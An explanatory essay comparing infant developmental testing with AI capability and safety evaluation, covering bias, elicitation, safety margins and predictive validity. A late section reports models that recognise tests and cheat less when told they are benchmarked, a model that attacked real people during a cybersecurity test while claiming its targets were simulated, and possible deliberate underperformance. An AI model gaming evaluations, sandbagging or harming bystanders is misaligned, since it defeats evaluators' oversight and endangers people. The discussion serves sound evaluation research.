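Two groups can have different pass rates on a fair item, so a gap between them doesn't prove bias. Psychologists look instead for measurement invariance, which means that a test item works the same way in different groups. If it does, children with the same underlying ability have the same chance of passing, whichever group they belong to:

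P(pass | ability, group) = P(pass | ability)

Suppose a test of motor skill includes "walks three steps" and "climbs onto a chair". Chairs are rare in the Tajik villages, so a child there may be strong and agile enough to climb onto one but never have tried. The table gives invented pass rates for children with the same overall motor skill.

| Overall motor skill | Walks three steps, homes with chairs | Walks three steps, homes without chairs | Climbs onto a chair, homes with chairs | Climbs onto a chair, homes without chairs |
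|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Suppose that 20% of the children in homes with chairs have low skill, 40% middle and 40% high, and that the proportions in the other homes are 40%, 40% and 20%. On the walking item, 56% of the first group and 44% of the second pass. That item is fair, because the gap comes entirely from a difference in skill. On the chair item, the pass rates are 56% and 20%, and most of that gap comes from whether the home has chairs.

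Checking whether a test item works the same way for different groups takes a lot of data, because researchers have to compare the groups at each level of ability. *Is Motor Milestone Assessment in Infancy Valid and Scaled Equally Across Sex* used data from 18,531 British babies to examine whether eight items from the Denver test work the same way for boys and girls and for babies of different birth weights and lengths of gestation. It did not compare babies from different cultures.

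An item can also be fair for one purpose and biased for another. A Tajik one-year-old who fails "walks alone" can't walk yet, so the item measures walking correctly. But it is biased when used to screen for neurological disorder, because healthy Tajik babies fail it more often than healthy Norwegian ones.

Suppose 5% of babies in each of two regions have a disorder, and 90% of those babies miss a walking item. In the first region, 10% of healthy babies also miss it, and in the second, where parents use cradles, 50% do. A baby who misses the item has a 32% chance of having the disorder in the first region and a 9% chance in the second.

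Local norms would correct this. If clinicians in the second place waited until the age at which only 10% of healthy babies there miss the item, a miss would be far more informative. But local norms can hide harm. If babies in a district walk late because they are hungry or often ill, a norm drawn from that district makes their lateness look ordinary. A prescriptive standard avoids this problem. A later local cutoff for walking seems reasonable in the Tajik villages, since the children catch up, as long as clinicians check separately for illness and malnutrition.

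### The people hidden in an AI threshold

Many AI thresholds include a norm for human performance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons both refer to people with a basic technical background or training. To measure how much a model helps such people, a developer must choose participants and decide what tools the comparison group gets and how long everyone has. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, used mostly undergraduates, with internet access and eight weeks.

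In the invented example below, a developer counts a model's help as significant if it raises the success rate on a harmless stand-in task by at least 10 percentage points. Every row uses the same model.

| Participants and time | Tools without the new model | Success without it | Success with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, eight weeks | Internet | 2% | 6% | Not significant |
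| Laboratory technicians, eight weeks | Internet | 20% | 40% | Significant |
| Laboratory technicians, eight weeks | Internet and last year's AI model | 34% | 40% | Not significant |
| Laboratory technicians, six months | Internet | 55% | 63% | Not significant |

A different rule would reverse some of these results. If the developer required the success rate to triple, the undergraduates would meet the test and the technicians would not. Neither rule accounts for how many people might try. The model would produce 40 extra successes if 1,000 people like the undergraduates attempted the task, and 10 if 50 people like the technicians attempted it with eight weeks to work.

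Comparing each model only with last year's can miss a large cumulative gain. Suppose every yearly model adds 6 points to the technicians' success rate. After five years the rate has risen by 30 points, yet no single model has crossed a 10-point threshold. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, but a fixed baseline becomes harder to test each year. Participants now have years of experience with chatbots, and search engines put AI-written answers above their results, so nobody can recruit a true 2021 comparison group.

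Developers have to choose whose performance sets the norm, but they can report that choice and test more than one group. The most relevant people are those who might plausibly attempt an attack, with the tools they could get and as much time as they would spend. If a developer doesn't know who those people are, it should base its decisions on the most worrying of the plausible groups.

Measurement invariance is also a problem when a developer compares a model's score with human scores. A person who answers difficult virology questions well has usually spent years in a laboratory, so the score is good evidence of practical skill. OpenAI's o3 outscored most of the experts on such questions without any laboratory experience. The same score therefore implies different things about a person and a model, and calling the model "expert-level" applies a norm from a group in which book knowledge usually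 accompanies practical skill.

### Dangerous abilities that people lack

Ordinary milestone charts don't prompt examiners to check whether a four-month-old can stand on a board. Some Icelandic babies could do this because somebody had tried to teach them. People who write lists of AI abilities can also miss skills they don't expect, and the problem is greater for them because their main model of a capable agent is a person.

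Several thresholds describe an AI model as a substitute for a person, such as a mid-career engineer or a scarce specialist. METR's time horizons also depend on how long people take to finish tasks, so a task that no person can finish has no measured length, although METR could estimate one.

Some of what makes AI models dangerous has no close human equivalent. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same knowledge and each able to read far faster than a person. A test based on one security expert's skills would include finding a flaw in a program, but not searching tens of thousands of programs in a weekend and sharing every discovery among all the copies. A checklist could therefore rate each ability as merely human and miss the effect of scale.

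Thresholds based on harm, such as Google's critical levels and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, are less exposed to this problem because they apply whether or not a human team could do the same. But someone still has to think of the route to harm before setting the threshold.

Open-ended testing helps fill the gap because it shows testers what a model does when nobody has specified the method. It revealed that Astra had used two previously unknown flaws that nobody had asked it to find. Paediatricians get some of the same benefit by asking parents what their child has been doing lately.

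### OpenAI's proposed limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed making human ability the explicit norm. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman want all the leading companies to follow these rules, so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

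They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a passage, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

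Perplexity is useful for ranking models on the same text, but it is a poor measure of how far they exceed people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that was not superintelligent. Perplexity also depends on the text, so developers would have to agree on whose writing to use. And two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they do after developers train them to use tools.

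OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this. It would use perplexity to place a model on the scale, but it would set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

Publishers of children's tests also update their norms. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Publishers therefore periodically test a new sample and reset the average to 100. A child who scores 73 on norms set ten years ago would score about 70 on new ones with the same answers.

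An AI limit set relative to human performance would use the same arithmetic, but with the opposite effect on caution. Suppose people score 100 on a scale and the limit is 20 points above them. A model that scores 125 is over the limit. If people improve to 110, the limit rises to 130 and the same model is allowed. Updating the norms for children makes a struggling child more likely to get help, whereas updating this limit would permit a more powerful model. A company that wanted to exceed the current limit would benefit from a high estimate of human progress, so someone else should make the estimate.

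That estimate also depends on whether people's abilities include what they can do with AI. If they do, a better model makes people more capable, which raises the limit and allows an even better model. AI could therefore raise the norm meant to restrain it, whereas a single child has almost no effect on the norm for other children.

A limit set relative to human ability makes most sense for oversight, because whether people can monitor a model depends on their abilities as well as the model's. It makes much less sense for weapons, because a model that can help a novice start an epidemic doesn't become safe when the average person gets better at reasoning, unless people also get better at stopping epidemics.

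In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal in its present form, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that loosens only after proof of safety can still stop a company that has no proof. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not.

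### Fairness to a child and accuracy about a model

A clinician who applies a biased milestone may tell a Tajik mother that her healthy baby has a disorder. Foreign norms can also change how people raise their children. Rano Dodojonova, a Tajik research assistant on Karasik's project who used a gahvora for her three children, told Science News that Tajik paediatricians who have adopted Western ideas now threaten its use.

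A badly chosen baseline for an AI model mainly misstates a risk. The mistake may harm people, but the model doesn't have a claim to a fair comparison as a baby does, whom a paediatrician would be wrong to judge against the earliest walkers in the world. A developer is therefore free to choose whichever credible comparison makes its model look most dangerous.

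## Failing a test and lacking the ability

A toddler who refuses to stack blocks in a clinic may stack them at home an hour later. Psychologists separate competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a given test). An examiner sees only performance and must infer competence from it. Tiredness, confusion about the instructions or a lack of opportunity to practise can cause a child to fail at something she can do. She may also pass without the ability if the test can be answered correctly another way.

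### Object permanence

Psychologists have argued for decades about when babies develop object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists after it disappears from view. Piaget tested it by covering a toy with a cloth. Babies younger than about nine months did not search for the toy, so he concluded that they did not know it was still there.

But searching takes more than knowing where the toy is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summarises the later objections in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A young baby who understands that hidden objects persist may still fail Piaget's test because it forgets the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to uncover it and pick it up.

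In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a test that required babies only to look. They showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. Then they put a box behind the screen. Sometimes the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped against it, and sometimes it swung all the way over, as though the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with that movement. When the box stood to one side, out of the screen's way, they didn't look longer at the full swing.

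Moore, Oakes and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* that researchers interpret longer looking as surprise because babies look longer at events that seem to break physical laws. On that interpretation, five-month-olds expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

Critics replied that looking time shows only that a baby can tell two events apart. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the experiment without the opening phase meant to bore the babies. Babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, so perhaps they just liked watching more movement. Other critics suspected that some babies had not yet tired of the full swing and preferred it because it was familiar.

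Neither explanation easily accounts for the original result with the box to one side. Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts also found in 1986 that five-month-olds would reach in the dark for an object they had seen before the lights went out. Their test didn't involve lifting a cloth or measuring looking time. Piaget's test therefore probably made babies seem less capable than they were, although researchers still disagree about how much a five-month-old understands. A baby might keep some trace of a hidden object without knowing enough to go and find it.

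### Babies and helpful puppets

The opposite mistake is to credit babies with an ability because they gave the expected response. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom used wooden shapes to put on a puppet show for babies. A circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it to the bottom. The researchers then let each baby reach for the triangle or the square. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Control experiments suggested that the babies were not simply choosing whichever shape moved upwards, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

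Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill after the triangle had helped it, but did not bounce after the square had pushed it down. In 2012 they varied when the circle bounced. Mitchell recounts that the babies tended to choose the shape from the scene with the bounce, and split evenly between the two shapes when the circle bounced in both scenes. The babies may have been choosing the shape they associated with a fun event.

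Hamlin answered in 2015 with new experiments. She argued that small differences in how Scarf's team staged the show could have kept babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. If they didn't see its goal, they had no reason to think anyone was helping.

In 2024 a team from 37 laboratories published a much larger replication, in which 49% of 567 babies chose the helper, about what chance would produce. Luck is still a poor explanation for the first result. If babies had no preference, at least 26 out of 28 would choose the helper in fewer than one in half a million experiments. Something about the original show or procedure probably influenced them, possibly the bounce. Babies could still have social preferences, but the hill experiment no longer provides good evidence of them.

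Several rival teams took 17 years to get that far with one experiment. AI developers often have weeks to interpret a test result, and usually nobody outside the company has looked for another explanation.

### Infant experiments as a model for testing AI

The psychologist Michael Frank thinks AI researchers should borrow from this tradition. His paper *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) compares studying AI to meeting aliens for the first time. Scientists would want to know whether the aliens had concepts like ours and understood other minds, and developmental psychologists already ask such questions about people who cannot explain themselves.

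Mitchell developed the idea into six principles, which she presented at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. She advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, and to run control experiments that test other explanations for a success. They should also vary the test items, investigate how a system reaches its answers, and distinguish performance from competence. Finally, they should study errors closely and publish results that contradict their hypotheses.

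Her example of a good control experiment is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 official investigators judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he noticed tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

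Moore and colleagues built such controls into tests of simple physical understanding for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. An AI system watches short videos and rates whether each event is plausible. For object permanence, the researchers combine three kinds of object, three kinds of movement and three outcomes: the object behaves normally, vanishes or appears from nowhere. Comparing results across the 27 combinations can show whether a system has trouble with hidden objects in general or only with, say, unfamiliar shapes. The researchers also measure how often a system calls a scene plausible when very little happens in it.

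Those controls matter because, in a related test of objects moving behind screens, every AI system tested was biased towards calling scenes implausible. A system that called every scene implausible would flag all the impossible events without understanding them.

### Task demands in language models

Piaget's cloth created what psychologists call a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) investigated whether such demands hide more ability in weaker AI models, as they seem to in younger children. They tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

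The researchers measured the same ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. In one problem from a test of reflective reasoning, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people are tempted to say the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding one, the researchers checked only whether it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. To test grammar, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or, in the less demanding version, directly compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences.

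For answers scored right or wrong, they calculated a "demand gap":

demand gap = ln(*p*_low / (1 − *p*_low)) − ln(*p*_high / (1 − *p*_high))

Here *p*_low is the model's accuracy when the demands are low, and *p*_high is its accuracy when they are high. The formula compares odds because a difference of a few percentage points matters more near the top of the scale. A model that scores 80% with low demands and 60% with high demands has the same demand gap, 0.98, as a model that scores 96% and 90%.

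The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, and this trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for reflective reasoning. Hu and Frank also tested ten saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. On both tasks they tried, the model showed the ability earlier in training on the less demanding version.

A developer that tests small or partly trained models to predict what a larger one will do could therefore underestimate the early models. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, even though part of the change was that the larger model could handle the test's demands. Hu and Frank do not claim that a small model resembles a young child. Today's leading models probably have little trouble understanding a grammar question, but they face other demands, such as using unfamiliar software or keeping track of a task for many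 hours.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of error on one test, ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three AI models for both an answer and the rule behind it, and compared the models with people who had done the same in an earlier study.

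Some of the models' rules worked only by coincidence. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least frequent colours, sorted them by their code numbers, and picked the second. Its answer was correct, but the code numbers were arbitrary and would not have helped in a similar puzzle with different colours.

Mitchell, who worked on the study, says the models used the intended rule in about 70% of their correct answers, and people in about 90% of theirs. The detailed figures in the table are for models that could also write and run code.

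| Solver | Form of the puzzles | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% |
| People | Images | 73% | 91.1% of the rules that researchers could classify |

The headline figures make the comparison with people look more secure than it is. The researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers, because those rules were missing or unclear. If none of those people had the intended rule, the human figure would fall to 74%, about the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use number tricks too.

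Accuracy also understated the models' abilities on image puzzles. Beger and colleagues report that o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of these puzzles but answered only 29.2% correctly. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and answered 5.8% correctly. The models often misread the size of the grid, so they could work out a rule and still fail to draw the answer. The image was a task demand, like the cloth in Piaget's experiments with babies.

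### Why the costs reverse

Clinicians look for missing skills and AI developers for dangerous ones, so each kind of mistake has opposite consequences in the two fields.

| Mistake | Consequence for a child | Consequence for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails despite having the ability | A false alarm and a needless follow-up | A missed danger and a release without the right safeguards |
| Passes without having the ability | A missed delay and late help | A false alarm and needless safeguards |

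Suppose 850 of 1,000 children have a skill, but 10% of those children fail the test because they are tired. A clinic will follow up 85 children unnecessarily. Now suppose 150 of 1,000 AI models have a dangerous ability, but 10% of those models fail the test because the testers gave them poor tools. Their developers will release 15 dangerous models without enough protection. In screening terms, these failures lower the specificity of the child's test but the sensitivity of the model's test.

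The clinic's mistakes also tend to get corrected, because a child who fails goes on to a longer assessment, where a specialist will probably see that she has the skill. But a model that seems harmless goes on sale, and the next people to look hard for its dangerous abilities may be attackers.

### Elicitation and safety margins

Developers use elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, to try to avoid missing a dangerous ability. Tools alone can make a large difference to a model's score. Beger and colleagues found that o3, on the same reasoning setting, solved 5.6% of the image puzzles when it couldn't run code and 29.2% when it could. A tester who had not let o3 run code would have reported less than a fifth of the score it could reach.

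Elicitation also includes getting past a model's refusals. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, so Hong and colleagues switched off the safety filters for their laboratory trial.

Even a skilled team will miss some methods that others discover later. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, acting at a lower level of measured ability than the one it considers dangerous:

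level for action = dangerous level / (gain from better elicitation × growth before the next test)

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete cyberattacks that would take an expert 40 hours. The developer thinks better tools could double the length of task its models can complete, and new training could multiply that length by 3.2 before the next test in six months. The 3.2 matches the rate of progress METR has recently measured. The developer should then act when its testers find that a model can complete cyberattacks that would take an expert about 6 hours, since 40 / (2 × 3.2) is 6.25.

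The gain from better elicitation is the hardest number in this calculation to estimate because it depends on methods nobody has found yet. A developer could estimate it by using today's best tools to retest models released a year ago, then comparing the new scores with those from before release. If the scores typically double, a twofold margin is a reasonable start, though past gains may not predict future ones.

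How much testing effort is enough depends partly on what the developer would do with the answer. In the earlier invented case, safeguards cost $1 billion and prevent an expected loss of $5 billion, so discovering the dangerous ability before release would be worth $4 billion. Another week of testing that costs $20 million, including the delay, is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of revealing an ability that earlier tests missed.

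Testers can base that probability on how much recent effort has raised the score. If the last week of work improved it greatly, they have no reason to think they have reached the limit. A flat score is more reassuring, but it may only mean that the team has run out of ideas. Similar scores from two teams working separately are better evidence, while a large difference shows that at least one team has left a lot of ability undiscovered.

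The effort should also match what attackers could plausibly do. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for new techniques and add safeguards later. If it lets people download the model, they can retrain it and experiment for years, and the company can't take it back. Tests before such a release should therefore include the kinds of retraining outsiders could afford.

Testers often have less time than this standard requires. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time with models before release, while the computing they need has become much more expensive. A short test may still find a dangerous ability, but a low score after a few days of testing is weak grounds for releasing a model. A developer that relies on such a score needs a wider safety margin.

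### When the reason for a right answer matters

Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether models had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles, so they counted coincidental rules against the models. A capability threshold has a different purpose. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers by copying a pattern from its training data, the hospital loses its records whether or not the model deeply understands software.

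The reason does matter if it affects what else the model can do. That is why OpenAI's second test of Astra, on newly disclosed software flaws, was so informative. A model that had only memorised attacks would have done badly on it, so Astra's success made memorisation a much less likely explanation.

Mitchell gives an example where new versions of a test exposed a weakness. In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver had to change a string of letters in the same way that "abc" had been changed to "abd". Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote these problems with the alphabet in a different order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

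More recent models still show some of this inconsistency. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles and tested each puzzle's rule on ten different grids. The best model answered 63% of the grids correctly, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the best model's errors had been independent, it would have got all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles. If it had understood each rule either fully or not at all, it would have done so on 63%. The actual result lies between these figures, so the model probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly successful one for many others. The study tested only openly available models, not the strongest models of 2026.

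A narrow skill is more dangerous when an attacker can choose the target. Many organisations run old software with known flaws, so an attacker can use a model that has memorised attacks to harm them, even if the model would fail against up-to-date systems. Someone trying to create a new kind of pathogen can't choose an easier target in this way, because the task itself requires the model to go beyond familiar cases. A developer could therefore reasonably discount memorised answers when judging whether a model has reached a threshold for novel weapons, but not a threshold for known ones.

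Failing a new version of a test also doesn't prove that a model lacks the general ability. The model may have it but struggle with the new format, as o3 did with images. The developer should therefore put as much effort into elicitation on the new version as on the old one before concluding that the ability is narrow.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike babies in a laboratory, who do not know what an experiment is for, AI models increasingly work out that they are being tested. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models have gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the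 level of American ones within a few months.

The institute's finding concerns alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries. Good behaviour is the reassuring result in an alignment test, so the main worry is that a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. The finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid any dangerous ability or that its capability scores were too low.

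*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved its results in opposite directions. Some of the models' apparent misbehaviour may therefore have come from misunderstanding the task, just as a child may fail a test because they misunderstood the instructions.

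Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

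Anthropic's audits raise the same concern but don't settle it. Reviewers looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it thought it was being tested, and linked such signs to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to trust the audits more or less.

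A model's belief that a situation is unreal also does not excuse what it does there. During a UK government cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

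A related danger for capability thresholds is that a model might underperform on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute published research on this problem in December 2025.

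## What early scores predict about later ability

A toddler's test score describes only how the child did that day, even if the examiner got the child's best performance and scored it perfectly. Parents usually want to know what the score means for the years ahead. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. Researchers measure it by testing the same children twice, often years apart, and comparing the scores.

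### What a correlation means for one child

Researchers usually report how well early scores predict later ones as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 0 if the early scores don't help and 1 if they predict the later ones perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance (the spread in later scores) that the early scores account for. With a correlation of 0.41, the early test accounts for about 17% of the variance (0.41² ≈ 0.168). The other 83% comes from everything else that affects a child, plus the errors in both tests.

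For a single child, suppose both tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Then

expected later score = 100 + *r* × (early score − 100)

standard deviation of the error = 15 × √(1 − *r*²)

When *r* is 0.41, a child who scores 70 on the early test has an expected later score of about 88, and 95% of such children will score between 61 and 115. Without the early test, the range would be 71 to 129. The test lowers the expected score by 12 points but narrows the range by only 9%.

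| Correlation | Variance accounted for | Expected later score of a child who scored 70 | 95% range | Chance of scoring below 70 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3% | 95 | 66 to 124 | 5% |
| 0.41 | 17% | 88 | 61 to 115 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 82 | 58 to 106 | 16% |
| 0.81 | 66% | 76 | 58 to 93 | 26% |

About 2% of all children score below 70, so a 10% chance of doing so later is a good reason to monitor a child, but not enough to tell the parents that their child will have a disability. Even with a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores, three-quarters of the children who first scored 70 would score higher the second time, because a very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as low ability.

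### From infancy to school age

Some of the more hopeful results come from tests of babies' attention and memory. In a habituation test, a researcher shows a baby the same picture repeatedly and measures how quickly the baby loses interest. In a recognition memory test, the baby sees a familiar picture beside a new one, and looking longer at the new one suggests that the baby remembers the familiar one.

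*A meta-analysis of infant habituation and recognition memory performance* (McCall and Carriger, 1993) pooled studies of both measures. Results from the first year of life predicted IQ between the ages of one and eight with an average correlation of 0.36, weighted by sample size, and a median raw correlation of 0.45. The weighted average may be lower because small studies reported stronger results than large ones, as often happens when researchers publish mainly positive findings. For children not at special risk, these tests predicted IQ better than standard infant tests did, but not consistently better than the parents' education and social class.

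Over a longer period the link is weaker. *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood* followed more than 1,000 twins and used two infant measures, interest in new objects and an examiner's rating of how well the baby kept to a task. These correlated with adult ability at 0.16 and 0.18, so each accounts for about 3% of the variance. The answer given in CU Boulder's announcement, *What does a baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence?* (2025), is "More than you think", which overstates correlations this small. Measures taken from the age of one or two onwards had much higher correlations with adult ability, ranging from 0.39 to 0.85.

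Bayley scores also predict later ability better when children are tested at an older age. In *Stability and predictability of Bayley Scales of Infant and Toddler Development*, Koshy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) recruited 251 newborns from poor districts of Vellore, in southern India. They gave the children the Bayley four times and tested the IQ of about 200 of them at five, seven and nine. The table gives the share of the variance in IQ that each set of Bayley scores accounted for.

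| Age at the Bayley test | IQ at 5 | IQ at 7 | IQ at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| 15 months | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| 24 months | 26% | 19% | 16% |
| 36 months | 29% | 26% | 23% |

Prediction improves as the children get older (down each column) and weakens as the gap between the tests grows (along each row). The IQ scores at ages five, seven and nine were much steadier, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 between them.

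Koshy and colleagues also calculated limits of agreement, the range that contains 95% of the differences between two scores for the same child. A child's cognitive score at 24 months could be from 9 points below to 21 points above the score at 36 months. Differences of that size are large enough to move a child from an ordinary result to a worrying one within a year on the same test.

Koshy and colleagues cite a similar result from Sweden, where Månsson, Stjernqvist and Serenius (2019) studied typically developing children. Bayley scores at two and a half accounted for 24% of the variance in IQ at six and a half, and the researchers judged them an insufficient guide to later ability. This suggests that poverty doesn't fully explain the Vellore result, even though almost half of the children there were stunted at two and nearly all had high levels of lead in their blood.

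The weakest result comes from a much larger group in rural Pakistan. Rasheed, Kvestad and colleagues (2023) started with 1,298 two-year-olds in *The predictive validity of Bayley Scales of Infant and Toddler Development-III*. Bayley scores at two accounted for 15% of the variance in IQ at four, but only 1% in reasoning test scores at about eight. Children whose language scores at two were below 70 had an average IQ of 73 at four, while those who scored above 85 averaged 78.

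The 1% figure probably understates how well the Bayley predicts later IQ. The researchers had time for only two parts of the IQ test at age eight, and IQ at age four hardly predicted those scores either, with a correlation of 0.10. The result at age four is more informative. Family circumstances and the child's growth alone accounted for 13% of the variance in IQ at that age, and adding the Bayley raised this to 20%.

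Other studies find that a child's home can predict later ability about as well as a test. *Predictive validity in middle childhood of short tests of early childhood development* compared the Bayley with several quicker tests, including a later version of the Denver. None of the quick tests was useful before 19 months. Before 31 months, a questionnaire about the care and stimulation a child gets at home predicted later ability as well as the Bayley did.

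The age at which children reach milestones is modestly linked to their ability as adults. *Associations of early developmental milestones with adult intelligence* compared mothers' records of 20 milestones with the IQs of 821 Danes aged 20 to 34. For several milestones, especially in language and social behaviour, children who reached them later had somewhat lower IQs as adults. For one milestone, average IQ ranged from 107.0 to 100.6 across groups that reached it at different ages. IQs vary far more than that within each group, so a parent can conclude very little from one late skill.

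### Children born early

Doctors most want a forecast for children at high medical risk, such as those born very early. In *Developmental Assessments in Preterm Children* (2016), Wong, Santhakumaran and colleagues pooled 24 studies of 3,133 children born at least eight weeks early or weighing under 1,500 grams. They treated developmental tests at 18 to 40 months as screening tests for a cognitive deficit at school age, defined as a score at least one standard deviation below average.

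The early test had a sensitivity of 55.0% and a specificity of 84.1%. If 300 of 1,000 such children later had a deficit at school, the test would flag 165 of them and miss 135. It would also flag 111 children without a later deficit. A child the test did not flag would still have a 19% chance of a deficit later.

Children who score very low early on often score higher later. Among 795 children born extremely early, almost two-thirds of those who scored below 70 at age two had an IQ of at least 70 at ten. For children born only a few weeks early, *Cognitive and Learning Outcomes in Late Preterm Infants at School Age* describes an American study in which 10.4% of those who scored below 70 at two were later in the bottom 5% for school readiness. A normal score at two was a much more reliable predictor, partly because most children born slightly early do well anyway.

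One study found a much stronger correlation than these. In it, 156 preterm children took the Bayley at two and an IQ test at four, and their scores correlated at 0.81, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. The tests were only two years apart, and prediction has already improved by age two. The sample probably matters too, because very preterm groups tend to include some children with severe delays, who score far below the rest on both tests.

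A wider spread of scores can raise a correlation without making the forecast for any child more precise. In the earlier example, the correlation was 0.41 and forecasts had an error of 13.7 points. If children with very low and very high scores were added until the spread of early scores doubled, and the error stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.67. Limits of agreement, or the typical error in points, are therefore more useful to a family than a correlation.

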